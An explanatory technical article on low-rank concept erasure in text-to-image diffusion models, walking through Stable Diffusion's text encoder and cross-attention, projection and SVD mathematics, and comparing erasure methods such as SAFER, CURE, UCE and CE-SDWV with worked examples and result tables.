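# Low-rank concept erasure in text-to-image diffusion models

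## What is concept erasure, and what does the text encoder do in an image generator?

Concept erasure means changing a trained image generator so that it no longer produces a chosen concept but keeps its other abilities. The generators covered here are text-to-image diffusion models, which turn a written prompt into a picture by starting from random noise and removing that noise in small steps. The concept to erase, called the target concept, may be an object, a painter's style, one person's face, or something as broad as nudity. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025), a prompt that asks for a painting in an erased artist's style should produce images that look nothing like that artist's work.

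The problem starts with the training data. Stable Diffusion, an openly released model and the usual test bed for erasure, learned from subsets of LAION-5B, a collection of about five billion captioned images from the web. According to the *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, published by the model's developers, CompVis, that collection contains adult material and "is not fit for product use without additional safety mechanisms". It also contains the work of living artists, and users found that they could imitate an artist by adding the artist's name to a prompt. Several artists had gone to court by the time *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) was written. Real people's faces raise privacy concerns too. *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy* (2026) covers celebrity faces as well as sexual content, and warns that somebody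 could reverse the technique to make a model better at generating explicit images.

Developers had two other remedies, and neither worked well. One is to clean the training data and retrain the model. The makers of Stable Diffusion 2.0 did this, which took 150,000 GPU-hours by Gandikota and colleagues' estimate. When the same researchers ran 4,703 prompts from a benchmark of inappropriate requests through versions 1.4 and 2.0, a nudity detector flagged 796 images from version 1.4 and still flagged 417 from version 2.0. Developers also can't retrain a model this way whenever an artist asks to opt out, the case that Kumari, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had in mind in *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. The other remedy is to filter the output. The first Stable Diffusion came with a filter, but the code and weights were public, so any user could switch it off.

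Editing the finished weights needs no new training run and leaves no separate filter to disable. Two of the first methods appeared in 2023. Gandikota and colleagues fine-tuned the image network to steer away from a named concept, while Kumari and colleagues trained it to draw a harmless anchor concept in the target's place, such as a dog for Snoopy. The second method took about five minutes per concept. The method in *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) erases 100 concepts in 4.3 seconds.

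### One prompt's way through Stable Diffusion 1.4

Researchers still compare erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, although it dates from 2022 and newer generators produce far better images. It follows the design in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2022) and has three parts: a text encoder, an image network that removes noise, and a decoder that produces the final pixels.

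*STEDiff* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the example prompt "a man riding a bicycle". A tokenizer splits the prompt into tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary of 49,408 words and word pieces. Here, each of the five words is one token. The tokenizer then adds a start marker before the tokens and an end marker after them, and repeats the end marker as padding until the list has 77 entries, 70 of which are padding in this case.

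The text encoder turns each of the 77 tokens into a vector, a list of 768 numbers. The length of this list is called the *embedding width*, and other generators use different widths. Together, the vectors form a 77 by 768 table called the text embedding, *e*. The encoder comes from CLIP, a pair of networks, one for text and one for images, trained to produce similar vectors for matching captions and pictures and dissimilar vectors for mismatched ones. Stable Diffusion's developers used CLIP's text network without training it further.

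Each token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it. So the vector for "man" contains nothing about the bicycle that comes later in the prompt, while the vector for "bicycle" also carries information about the man. The end marker and the padding come last, so they carry information about the whole prompt. *Uncovering the Text Embedding in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) points out that CLIP, unlike many language models, does not blank out its padding, so the information there matters.

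The padding can affect the image more than the prompt's own words do. In *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings*, Kim and No (2026) took 458 prompts for which version 1.4 reproduces a training image almost exactly, and set parts of the embedding to zero. When they removed the vectors of the prompt's own words, the images stayed close to the originals, with a similarity score of 0.42 on a scale where they treat 0.5 as barely distinguishable. When they kept only those vectors, the images degraded badly and the score dropped to 0.04. The balance may differ for ordinary prompts, whose images are not memorized. Blanking the vector at the position of "bicycle" still leaves 71 later vectors that all carry information about a bicycle, so an edit has to remove the concept from every vector in the table.

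The image network, a U-Net, works on a compressed version of the picture, called a latent, rather than on pixels. For an image of 512 by 512 pixels, the latent is a grid of 64 by 64 cells with four numbers in each, which is 48 times fewer numbers than in the original image. Generation starts with a grid of pure noise. At every step the network estimates the noise in the grid, and the program subtracts part of it.

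The prompt enters this process through cross-attention layers. Each of them has two weight matrices of its own, W_k and W_v, and multiplies every token's vector by both:

K = W_k e,  V = W_v e

The results are 77 keys and 77 values. From each location in the grid the layer also computes a query, *q*. It compares the query with all the keys, turns the 77 scores into positive weights that add up to one, and mixes the values in those proportions:

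output = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a₇₇v₇₇,  where a = softmax(q·k₁/√m, …, q·k₇₇/√m)

Here *m* is the length of a key, and softmax is the function that turns scores into such weights. Roughly, a token's key determines where in the picture it has an effect, and its value determines what it contributes. A location where a wheel is forming might put most of its weight on "bicycle" and so take in mostly that token's value. Gandikota and colleagues call these layers a gateway to the prompt. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the prompt affects the image only through these layers, which is why so many erasure methods change either the embedding or the two matrices that multiply it.

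One more operation strengthens the prompt's effect. In classifier-free guidance the network makes two noise estimates at each step, one with the prompt's embedding and one with the embedding of an empty prompt, and the program exaggerates the difference:

noise = n_empty + s (n_prompt − n_empty)

Calvin University's teaching notebook *Stable Diffusion Deep Dive* uses typical settings of 30 steps and a guidance scale *s* of 7.5. The network can handle an empty prompt because the developers dropped the text from 10% of the examples in the last stages of training. Guidance makes erasure harder because it also multiplies the effect of any trace of the target that an edit leaves behind. After the last denoising step, the decoder expands the grid into the finished image.

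### Directions, projections and null spaces

Low-rank erasure treats the 768 numbers in a token's vector, *e*, as coordinates in a space. If there were only three, the vector could be pictured as an arrow from one corner of a room to a point inside it. A direction is an arrow of length one, *u*, and the product u·e (the sum of the products of matching coordinates) gives how far *e* extends along *u*. A concept direction is one along which the presence of a concept varies. For example, vectors from prompts about bicycles extend further along a bicycle direction than vectors from prompts about chairs.

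Sun and colleagues ran a small test on the key and value matrices, and the result is consistent with the idea that a concept is a direction rather than a length. Halving every weight had almost no effect on pictures of a cat, but rotating all the columns of a matrix together by a small angle, which leaves their lengths unchanged, visibly changed what the pictures showed. However, the test covered only one word, was judged by eye, and changed the weights rather than the embedding itself.

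Projection removes a vector's component along a chosen direction. For example, if the direction is u = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the vector is e = (5, 0, 2), then u·e = 3, so the component of e along u is 3u = (1.8, 2.4, 0). Subtracting it from e leaves (3.2, −2.4, 2), which has no component along u. Multiplying by the matrix P = I − uuᵀ does the same for any vector, where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. Applying P a second time has no further effect.

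The span of several directions is the subspace of all vectors formed by adding multiples of them. One direction spans a line, and two different ones span a plane. A concept subspace is the span of a concept's directions, and its dimension is the rank of the erasure. If the columns of a matrix U are perpendicular unit vectors that span this subspace, the projection P = I − UUᵀ removes all of the concept's directions. "Low-rank" means that U has few columns compared with 768.

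Many methods find a concept's directions with singular value decomposition (SVD). The researcher collects the embeddings of many prompts that mention the concept and stacks them as rows of a table. Each row is a point in the embedding space. SVD finds the direction in which these points extend furthest from the origin, then the next furthest at right angles to the first, and so on. Each direction has a singular value that measures this extent. If the researcher first subtracts the average embedding, the singular values measure extent from the centre of the points instead. The number of singular values above zero is the rank of the table. The erasure method *CE-SDWV* (2025) defines the concept subspace as the span of *k* directions found this way. SVD can also strengthen a concept, as when Zhang and colleagues enlarge the singular values of a prompt's embedding so that the generator does not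 leave out an object the user asked for.

The retain set is the list of concepts that an edit should leave unchanged. If the edit adds a matrix Δ to W_v, the value for a retained concept with embedding *r* changes by Δr. When Δ responds only to directions at right angles to *r*, Δr is zero and the value stays the same. The null space is the set of directions at right angles to every retained embedding. In three dimensions, one retained embedding leaves a plane of directions to edit in, and two that aren't parallel leave a line. Three that don't lie in one plane leave no direction to edit in.

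In practice, retained embeddings rarely have exactly zero component along any direction, so methods use directions along which they have almost none, which makes the protection approximate. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026), following an earlier method named SPEED, multiplies the retain set's table of embeddings by its own transpose and keeps the directions whose eigenvalue, in effect the squared singular value, is below 0.1.

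### Textual inversion, LoRA and the word "low-rank"

Textual inversion learns a pseudo-word for a concept that is hard to describe in words. Training keeps the model's weights frozen and adjusts one new vector in the text encoder's vocabulary until prompts containing the pseudo-word reproduce what a few given images show. Erasure methods use these pseudo-words before and after editing a model. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Reliable Diffusion Models via Subspace Projection*, learn one from a reference image to locate the concept they want to remove. Saha, Anguluri and Gaur (2026), in *To Erase, or Not to Erase*, search the edited model for pseudo-words that bring the concept back, then remove those too.

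LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a way to fine-tune a model with little compute. It freezes a weight matrix and trains a small update to it, written as the product of two thin matrices. For a 768 by 768 matrix, a rank-one update requires training 1,536 numbers instead of 589,824.

"Low-rank" is ambiguous in this literature because several erasure methods train LoRAs. In LoRA, the term describes a change to the weights, not the number of directions a concept occupies in the embedding. Low-rank concept erasure removes a subspace of few dimensions that carries the target from the embedding space. A method can be low-rank in both senses. Projecting out a single direction *u* before applying a weight matrix W gives W(I − uuᵀ) = W − (Wu)uᵀ, which is a rank-one update to W. This update is computed directly from W and *u*, without training the weights.

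### The two aims

Every erasure method has to remove the target concept and leave other concepts unchanged. Many methods minimize the sum of two errors, one measuring how far targets are from the anchor concepts meant to replace them, and the other measuring how much retained concepts change.

The first aim, removing the concept, requires more than blocking its name. After earlier methods had erased Van Gogh's style from models, Chen and colleagues got it back by prompting for "Vincent Gogh" or "Starry Night". The second aim, preserving other concepts, is harder to meet when a method erases the target aggressively. Kumari and colleagues first trained the model to do badly on the target, and found that closely related concepts got worse too, such as the robot BB8 when the target was R2D2. Saha and colleagues report the same problem in methods built to withstand attacks, where removing "garbage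 truck" also suppresses "tow truck".

In the picture of the room, the arrows for the two trucks point in similar directions. Projection shortens every arrow that has a component along the deleted direction, whatever it stands for. If the "tow truck" arrow lies at 30 degrees to that direction, it loses half its length.

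## How does deleting a direction from a prompt's embedding delete a concept?

The image network receives the prompt only as token vectors. If it draws a concept according to how far those vectors extend along certain directions, setting that extent to zero should stop it from drawing the concept. Whether real models work this way is an empirical question.

Let the columns of U be the concept's r directions, perpendicular unit vectors as before. Any token vector e then splits into two parts, e = Ua + n, where Ua is a mix of the concept's directions and n is perpendicular to all of them. Multiplying both sides by Uᵀ gives a = Uᵀe, because UᵀU = I and Uᵀn = 0. The part to keep is n, so the edited vector is

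e' = e − UUᵀe = (I − UUᵀ)e

The projected embedding e' is the closest vector to e that has no component along the concept's directions, so projection is the smallest change to e that removes those components.

Suppose the direction to delete is u = (0.6, 0.8, 0), and a prompt that names the target contains the vector e = (2, 1, 3). Since u·e = 2, projection subtracts 2u = (1.2, 1.6, 0) and leaves e' = (0.8, −0.6, 3). Projection also changes b = (1, 0, 2), a vector from a prompt that doesn't name the target. Since u·b = 0.6, it subtracts 0.6u and leaves b' = (0.64, −0.48, 2). This turns e by about 32 degrees and b by about 16. Like the "tow truck" arrow, b moves because it overlaps with u.

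Real concepts can overlap a lot. *Precise, Fast, and Low-cost Concept Erasure in Value Space* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports a cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) of 0.65 between Snoopy and Mickey Mouse. At that angle, deleting Snoopy's direction would shorten Mickey's vector by 24% and turn it by about 40 degrees. The paper's method, AdaVD, which edits the values inside the cross-attention layers, therefore varies how much it subtracts. It subtracts almost nothing when the cosine is well below 0.93. When the vectors coincide, it subtracts nearly twice the component, which nearly reverses the component instead of just deleting it.

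### The same edit in the weights

As with a single direction, projecting the token vectors has the same effect as editing the key or value matrix W that multiplies them:

W(I − UUᵀ)e = W'e,  where W' = W − WUUᵀ

For example, let W have the rows (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Multiplying the projected vector (0.8, −0.6, 3) by W gives (0.2, 3). The edited matrix W' has the rows (0.16, −0.12, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and multiplying the original vector (2, 1, 3) by W' gives the same result. The change to the weights is −WUUᵀ. Its product with e depends only on the r numbers in Uᵀe, so its rank is at most r.

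*CURE* (Das Biswas, Roy and Roy, 2025) uses this equivalence. It computes a softened projection from text embeddings, adjusted to help preserve the concepts the model should keep, and multiplies the key and value matrices by this projection. The edit takes about two seconds, changes 2.23% of the model's weights and adds no computation when the model generates an image.

Editing the embeddings is equivalent to editing W only if the program projects every vector that W receives. A weight edit also affects the start marker and the empty prompt used for guidance, which an embedding edit can leave unchanged. Wang and colleagues exempt the start marker because it carries no information about the particular prompt. The strength of their edit also depends on the prompt, which a fixed matrix cannot reproduce.

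Papers write the product in different orders. The formulas above treat token vectors as columns, so W stands to the left of the vector and the edited matrix is WP, with P = I − UUᵀ. Wang and colleagues store token vectors as rows and put W on the right, so projecting the embedding puts P to the left of W. This is probably also how to read the Pw that Chen and colleagues write. Moon, Jun and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Subspaces in Diffusion Models*, also put their operator to the left of W, but they use columns, so it acts on the keys and values that W produces rather than on the embedding. The meaning of U also varies. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, by Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), its columns span the part to keep, so the projection is UUᵀ.

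### Why several directions have to go together

The formula requires perpendicular columns, and directions from different prompts or images are rarely perpendicular. For example, if u₁ = (1, 0, 0) and u₂ = (0.6, 0.8, 0), removing u₂ from (0, 1, 0) leaves (−0.48, 0.36, 0). Removing u₁ from that leaves (0, 0.36, 0), which has a component of 0.288 along u₂, so the second step has brought back part of what the first deleted. Removing them in the opposite order gives (−0.48, 0.36, 0), which has no component along u₂ but has one of −0.48 along u₁.

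Using u₁ and u₂ themselves as the columns of U doesn't work, because the formula then subtracts their shared part twice. For example, the vector (1, 0, 0) has a component of 0.6 along u₂. The formula turns it into (−0.36, −0.48, 0), whose component along u₂ is −0.6 instead of 0.

The remedy is to make the directions perpendicular first. Subtracting from u₂ its component along u₁ leaves (0, 0.8, 0), and scaling that to length one gives (0, 1, 0). With (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) as the columns of U, projection removes the whole plane that u₁ and u₂ span, and nothing of (0, 1, 0) is left. This procedure is called Gram–Schmidt orthogonalization. There is also a formula that works on the original directions, provided none is a combination of the others. With those directions as the columns of C, it is

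P = I − C(CᵀC)⁻¹Cᵀ

The matrix CᵀC holds the overlaps between the directions, and its inverse corrects for counting them twice. Wang and colleagues give both versions. *SAFREE* (Yoon, Yu and colleagues, 2024) uses the second to remove the span of a list of unwanted keywords. Saha and colleagues orthogonalize the whole set again each time they add a direction. Chen and colleagues instead multiply single-direction projections in sequence, which is equivalent to removing the directions jointly only when they are perpendicular.

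### What has to be true of the model

The algebra guarantees that a component is gone. It doesn't guarantee that the concept is gone, which takes three assumptions about the model.

One assumption is that the concept is linear in embedding space, so that it adds a component along the same few directions whatever else the prompt contains. Chen and colleagues write this as e = αv + o + κ, where αv is a multiple of the concept's direction v, o represents the object in the picture, and κ is the remainder. Trager, Perera and colleagues (2023) give decent evidence for something like this in *Linear Spaces of Meanings*, where they found that CLIP's embeddings of composite phrases are often close to sums of this kind. If the sums were exact, changing "a blue bike" to "a red bike" would change the embedding by the same amount and in the same direction as changing "a blue house" to "a red house". They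 also note that "green house" is a difficult case because it has a meaning of its own. However, they studied embeddings with one vector per text, while Stable Diffusion uses 77 vectors per prompt.

Chen and colleagues tried the idea on Stable Diffusion 1.4 by running SVD on embeddings of prompts that name Van Gogh and deleting one of the resulting directions at a time. Deleting the strongest direction removed his style and kept the objects in the picture, while deleting any of the others left some of the style. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one style and a handful of images judged by eye.

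If a concept isn't encoded linearly, deleting the directions that a linear method finds can leave the concept readable in another way. Suppose that (1, 1) and (−1, −1) carry the concept and that (1, −1) and (−1, 1) don't. The two groups have the same average, so comparing averages gives no direction to delete. But the product of the coordinates is 1 for the first group and −1 for the second, and a nonlinear network, such as the one that generates the image, can learn to use that difference. Saillenfest and Lemberger, who remove attributes such as gender from text embeddings, point out that nonlinear classifiers can still recover an attribute after linear erasure.

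*GrOCE* (2025) makes a related objection to AdaVD, arguing that some concepts, such as "weapon", fill irregular regions that no flat boundary separates from everything else. This objection only partly applies to projection, which can delete every direction along which such a region extends, though deleting more directions causes more side effects. *Prototype-Guided Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) likewise argues that a single direction can't represent a broad concept such as sexual content.

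Projection with a fixed P also relies on the same directions working for every prompt and every token position. But the vectors of other words carry traces of the target too, enough to bring it back according to *MACE* (2024). A direction taken only from the vector for "airplane" may miss those traces. AdaVD's formula allows a separate direction at each position, but in practice Wang and colleagues copy the vector of the target's last word into every position after the start marker. They reason that this vector already contains the key information about the whole name.

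Moon and colleagues tested whether directions carry over to new wording. They used six phrasings of each target to compute two sets of directions, one from text embeddings and one from the outputs of the cross-attention layers during denoising. They then trained a simple classifier on each set to recognise the target, and tested both on prompts with more varied wording. The classifier that used cross-attention outputs recognised the target in about five times as many of these prompts. The gap suggests that directions learned from a few text templates can fit the templates better than the concept, though six phrasings is a small sample and the test measured recognition rather than erasure.

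Deleting a direction also assumes that the denoiser can handle vectors unlike its training data. It was trained on the embeddings of real captions, and a projected vector is usually not the embedding of any text. If the denoiser handles such vectors badly, the image may lose quality or become unrelated to the prompt. Yoon and colleagues report that hard filtering of a prompt does lower image quality. They therefore project the suspicious tokens twice, first out of the span of the unwanted keywords and then back into a space built from the prompt's own embeddings. As with other sequences of projections, the second can restore part of what the first removed.

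The worry seems exaggerated for ordinary prompts. Moon and colleagues generated images from 30,000 everyday captions and computed FID, which measures how much generated images differ statistically from real ones (lower is better). The unedited model scored 13.2 and CURE scored between 13.8 and 14.1. SAFREE scored between 22 and 26 despite its second projection, possibly because it also intervenes in the denoising. However, everyday captions rarely mention the target concept, so these scores give little information about the prompts whose vectors move most.

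### Deleting a component or replacing it

Another difficulty is that zero isn't a neutral value. Trager and colleagues note that the origin of CLIP's text space doesn't correspond to the empty text. Suppose that ordinary prompts extend about 1.4 along u, and that e = (2, 1, 3) extends 2. Projection reduces this to 0, which is further from 1.4 than 2 was. Setting it to 1.4 instead would give (1.64, 0.52, 3). *Semantic Surgery* (2025) avoids the problem by measuring the concept from the empty prompt, subtracting a multiple of the difference between the target's embedding and the empty prompt's. Overlap between concepts causes trouble here too, so to erase several concepts it subtracts one joint difference.

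Many methods go further and put an anchor concept in the target's place. If c is the target's embedding and c* the anchor's, they look for a matrix with W'c = Wc*. The smallest change to W that achieves this is

W' = W + W(c* − c)cᵀ/(c·c)

If the anchor c* is the zero vector, replacement is exactly the projection that removes c, so deletion is a special case of replacement. In the running example, let c = u and c* = (0, 0, 1). Replacement turns e into (0.8, −0.6, 5), removing 2 units of the target and adding 2 of the anchor. The non-target embedding b becomes (0.64, −0.48, 2.6), so it also gains a little of the anchor.

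Replacement has the advantage of giving the network keys and values it could have seen in training. *TRACE* (2025) proves that if a word's keys and values equal the anchor's in every layer and at every step, the word has exactly the same effect in attention as the anchor would. The proof covers only the word's own vector, not the traces of the word in its neighbours' vectors. *MACE* addresses those traces by changing the neighbours' keys and values too. In a prompt about an airplane, the other words get the keys they would have if the prompt said "sky" instead.

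The anchor can be a whole subspace, as in *SuMa* (2025), which maps the target's subspace onto a reference subspace. This makes the match looser, and Sun and colleagues, who also work with subspaces, warn that their images may show something between concepts instead of the intended anchor. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) computes the anchor by projecting the target onto the span of several safe concepts, which keeps the change to the weights small.

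The best-known replacement method is Unified Concept Editing (UCE), which jointly minimizes the errors on target and retained concepts. According to the *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (2024), UCE's anchor for objects is the embedding of the empty prompt, which is not the zero vector. Moon and colleagues ran UCE and CURE on Stable Diffusion 1.5, with 10,000 varied prompts for each target. The table gives the percentage of images in which a detector found the target and, for prompts that asked for one of nine related concepts, the percentage in which it found that concept.

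| | Target: unedited | Target: CURE | Target: UCE | Related: unedited | Related: CURE | Related: UCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists' styles | 65.5 | 42.7 | 37.2 | 63.6 | 58.7 | 14.0 |
| Characters | 85.5 | 46.3 | 1.1 | 66.3 | 58.3 | 48.2 |
| Celebrities | 68.5 | 48.2 | 0.2 | 62.1 | 58.9 | 47.4 |

Replacement erased characters and celebrities almost completely, while the softened deletion left about half or more of the original detections. Replacement also damaged related concepts more, especially styles. UCE, like CURE, takes its vectors from text, so text-derived directions can't be the only reason for CURE's weak erasure.

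Das Biswas and colleagues got the opposite ranking for Van Gogh. With GPT-4o as judge, his style was recognised in 30% of the images after CURE and in 95% after UCE, the same rate as for the unedited model. Their test used only 20 prompts per artist, so Moon and colleagues' figures deserve more weight. Neither comparison isolates the effect of deleting rather than replacing, because the two methods also differ in other ways.

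## How are the directions learned?

A text-to-image model doesn't come with labeled concept directions, so researchers have to estimate them from examples, which can be sentences that mention the concept or pictures that show it. Some newer methods skip this step and adjust the embedding by gradient descent during image generation until a detector no longer finds the concept.

### From prompts

For their method SAFER, Chen and colleagues asked ChatGPT for prompts that have only the concept in common, such as paintings of different objects in Monet's style. They encoded the prompts, stacked the embeddings as the rows of a matrix and ran SVD on it. The first singular vector is the concept direction. The paper calls it a left singular vector, but with embeddings as rows it must be a right one, because left singular vectors have one entry per prompt rather than one per embedding coordinate.

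The reason to expect the concept in first place is the model from the previous section, now written for prompt number *i*:

e_i = α_i v + o_i + κ_i

All prompts share the direction v, while the objects o_i and the remainders κ_i vary at random and average to zero. Chen and colleagues examine the Gram matrix EEᵀ, which holds the dot products between prompt embeddings. They conclude that the object and remainder terms vanish from its expected value because they are independent, leaving only the concept.

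That step contains a mistake. Two different prompts have independent objects, so the expected value of o_i·o_j is indeed zero. But the diagonal of the matrix pairs each prompt with itself, and o_i·o_i is a squared length, which can't average to zero unless the objects contribute nothing at all. If v has length one and every prompt has the same strength α, the expected Gram matrix is

α²J + s²I

where J is the N by N matrix of ones and s² is the average squared length of o_i + κ_i. The extra term adds s² to every eigenvalue and leaves the concept's eigenvector as it was. The eigenvalue for the shared concept is Nα² + s², and all the others are s². With α = 3, s = 1 and four prompts, the matrix has 10 on the diagonal and 9 everywhere else, and its eigenvalues are 37, 1, 1 and 1. So the concept still leads, by a margin that grows with the number of prompts.

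However, the expected matrix can hide a problem. Suppose the concept adds (3, 0) to every prompt, and the object adds (0, 4) to the half that are portraits and (0, −4) to the half that are landscapes. The product of two prompts' objects is then always 16 or −16, never zero, even though these products average to about zero. The rows of the table are (3, 4) and (3, −4), so the squares add up to 9N along the first axis and 16N along the second. SVD therefore ranks the difference between portraits and landscapes above the concept. The concept comes first only if it outweighs the variation in objects along every direction, so it is safer to use prompts that differ in many small ways than in one big way.

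The derivation also assumes that the embeddings have an average of zero. Subtracting the average would satisfy this assumption, but if every prompt contains the same amount of the concept, it would also remove the concept from the embeddings. If the average is kept, the leading SVD components tend to capture whatever the prompts share, including phrases like "a painting of" and any offset common to all CLIP text embeddings. Chen and colleagues show that the first component explains much more of the variance than the second, both for Monet's style and for airplanes. A common offset could produce the same result, so a control with prompts that don't mention the concept would make the finding more informative.

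Paired prompts avoid this difficulty. *SHIFT* (2026), a method for the transformer-based generators that have largely replaced U-Nets, uses pairs such as "an elephant" and "an elephant in cyberpunk style". In terms of the model above, subtracting one from the other gives

(αv + o + κ) − (o + κ') = αv + κ − κ'

so the object and any common offset cancel. Averaging over many pairs then shrinks what is left of the remainders. The method takes these differences from the prompt's summary vector and from the text states inside the transformer, with a separate average for every token, layer and denoising step. *Prototype-Guided Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* also starts from prompts with and without the concept, but compares the images they produce.

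Another weakness of prompts is that one name is a poor sample of a concept. *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) runs SVD on the embeddings of the target's own tokens, so a two-token name gives at most two directions. *CE-SDWV* instead has GPT-4 build a vocabulary. For sexual content, GPT-4 lists related words such as "undressed" and "unclothed", adds synonyms, and writes sentences about a man or a woman, into which the researchers insert words from the list. They then collect the vectors of these words and of the end markers, 4,769 in total, and use SVD to extract the five leading directions. For objects and styles, they fill in a single template, "an image of {object} in {artistic style} style", which yields about 1,500 vectors per object.

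To clean a user's prompt, the program appends each of its token vectors to the table as an extra row, repeats the SVD, sets the leading singular values to zero and uses the resulting row as the cleaned vector. This is nearly the same as projecting out fixed directions, because adding one row to thousands rotates the directions by only 0.0056 degrees on average. In images generated from the benchmark's 4,703 inappropriate requests, a nudity detector found 84 exposed body parts with this method, 743 with the unedited model and 111 with MACE.

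Unexpectedly, enlarging the vocabulary table from 50 to 4,000 vectors hardly changed the number of detections, which stayed between 87 and 101, but it lowered FID on everyday captions from 15.9 to 13.8 (lower is better). The extra text made the directions cleaner without making the erasure stronger, which fits the idea that the contributions of unrelated words average out.

Nearly every sentence in the sexual-content set mentions a person, so "person" is as much a shared component as nudity and can't average out. The low FID suggests that this contamination does little damage in practice, though a repair stage is partly responsible for the score. In the last 20 of 50 denoising steps, *CE-SDWV* adjusts the cleaned embedding to move the network's noise estimate back towards the original one, and removes the part of each adjustment that lies in the concept subspace. Without any repair, FID was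 16.9 and the detector found 78 body parts. Repair without the removal step improved FID but raised the count to 134, while the full method ended at 84. This is good evidence that the directions represent nudity, since blocking them during repair kept most of it from coming back.

### From reference images

A painter's style is hard to specify in words, so SAFER can start from a reference image instead. Textual inversion first learns a pseudo-word for the image. The pseudo-word's vector is an input to the encoder, but projection acts on the encoder's output. Chen and colleagues therefore insert the pseudo-word into many prompt templates, encode those prompts, run the same SVD as before and keep the first singular vector.

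When Van Gogh's components were deleted one at a time, as described earlier, only deleting the first removed his style. Another experiment reversed the edit by multiplying the embedding by I + λuuᵀ, which enlarges its component along the direction *u*. As λ grew, pictures of a sunflower and a village gained swirling brushstrokes and bold colour contrasts, although the prompts named no artist. A direction that held only template words would be unlikely to have this effect. But the result also implies that both prompts already had a component along *u*, because otherwise the formula would have had nothing to enlarge. Deleting *u* must therefore change the embeddings of such ordinary prompts too.

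A single painting can't represent a painter who worked in several styles, so SAFER adds directions from more images. It repeats the inversion and the SVD for each new image and multiplies the resulting projections together. An image network compares each new image with the first, and SAFER adds the new direction only if the similarity exceeds a threshold. This rule seems to work against the goal of covering several styles, because the images most like the first should yield nearly the same direction again, while images in the painter's other styles may fall below the threshold.

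An experiment on Monet compared three versions of the method. Directions learned from prompts containing "Claude Monet" erased his style when a prompt used only his name. They failed for "impression sunrise" and for "water lily", even when the "water lily" prompt also named Monet. A direction learned from the painting *Water Lilies* worked for "water lily" but left traces of his style for "impression sunrise". Using several paintings removed those traces. The comparison rests on a few images judged by eye. It also doesn't isolate the effect of using pictures, because the text-only version learned from prompts that used only Monet's name. Prompts listing the titles of his paintings might have narrowed the difference.

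For a larger test, Chen and colleagues used a network trained to compare artistic styles. For each generated image, they found the highest similarity to any real painting in the relevant style, then averaged these scores. Successful erasure gives a low average for the erased style while keeping the averages for other styles high.

| Erased style | Target: unedited | Target: SAFER | Target: MACE | Target: UCE | Others: unedited | Others: SAFER | Others: MACE | Others: UCE |
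|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh | 0.89 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Picasso | 0.71 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| Monet | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.70 |

SAFER removed the most of each target style, though its lead over MACE is negligible for Monet. Paintings by different artists resemble each other to some degree, so a score of 0.30 doesn't mean that 30% of the style remains. Erasing Van Gogh also reduced the scores for other styles by almost a third, from 0.68 to 0.48, which is harder to reconcile with the paper's claim of minimal disruption.

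One possible cause is that a pseudo-word learned from a painting captures its subject and the fact that it is a painting, as well as its style. Since the pseudo-word occurs in every template, SVD cannot separate these features from the style. Inverting several paintings with different subjects would help only if the method isolated the features they share. SAFER instead removes the leading direction for each painting, including any features other than style that the direction contains.

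*SuMa* also builds its target subspace from repeated textual inversions. It reports that erasing the subspace also erases tokens for related concepts whose cosine similarity to the subspace exceeds 0.6. This would explain how an edit can block wordings that its makers never listed, and it gives a rough idea of which neighbouring concepts might be erased unintentionally.

Images can guide erasure without an explicit direction. In *Erasing Concepts from Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Few-shot Unlearning*, Fuchi and Takagi (2024) reversed the objective of textual inversion. They trained the text encoder for a few passes to make the model worse at reproducing four images of the target. After they erased the Eiffel Tower, the model produced other towers. This method also has side effects. When they erased Monet's style, the score for how well images matched their prompts fell from 0.276 to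 0.179 for Monet and from 0.264 to 0.207 for Van Gogh. Fuchi and Takagi consider this score a poor measure of erasure.

### By gradient descent

The methods so far choose directions before the user types a prompt. Sakurai, Yan and Xu (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling for Safe Text-Guided Image Generation via Intermediate Clean Estimates*, learn a correction for each image while the model is drawing it. They leave the weights alone and add a low-rank table to the prompt's embedding:

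e' = e + BA

In Stable Diffusion 1.4, *e* is the whole 77 by 768 table, B is 77 by R and A is R by 768. Projection is a special case of this formula. Deleting one direction *u* from every row of *e* gives e − (eu)uᵀ, so B would be −eu and A would be uᵀ, with R = 1. In the learned version, gradient descent sets both the direction and how far each token moves along it.

B starts at zero, so at first the prompt is unchanged. At each denoising step the program estimates the finished image from the current noisy one, decodes it and computes its CLIP image embedding *z*. It compares *z* with the CLIP text embedding t_k of each forbidden concept, and the loss is

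L = Σ_k max(0, cos(z, t_k) − τ)

with a threshold τ of 0.19. A cosine of 0.25 gives a loss of 0.06. A cosine of 0.18 gives zero, and then there is no gradient and the prompt stays as it is. At the first step with a positive loss, the program takes a few gradient steps on A and B, then starts again from the same initial noise with the corrected embedding. It searches only the first 10 of 28 denoising steps for a violation, and the stronger of the two standard settings allows five rounds of five gradient steps.

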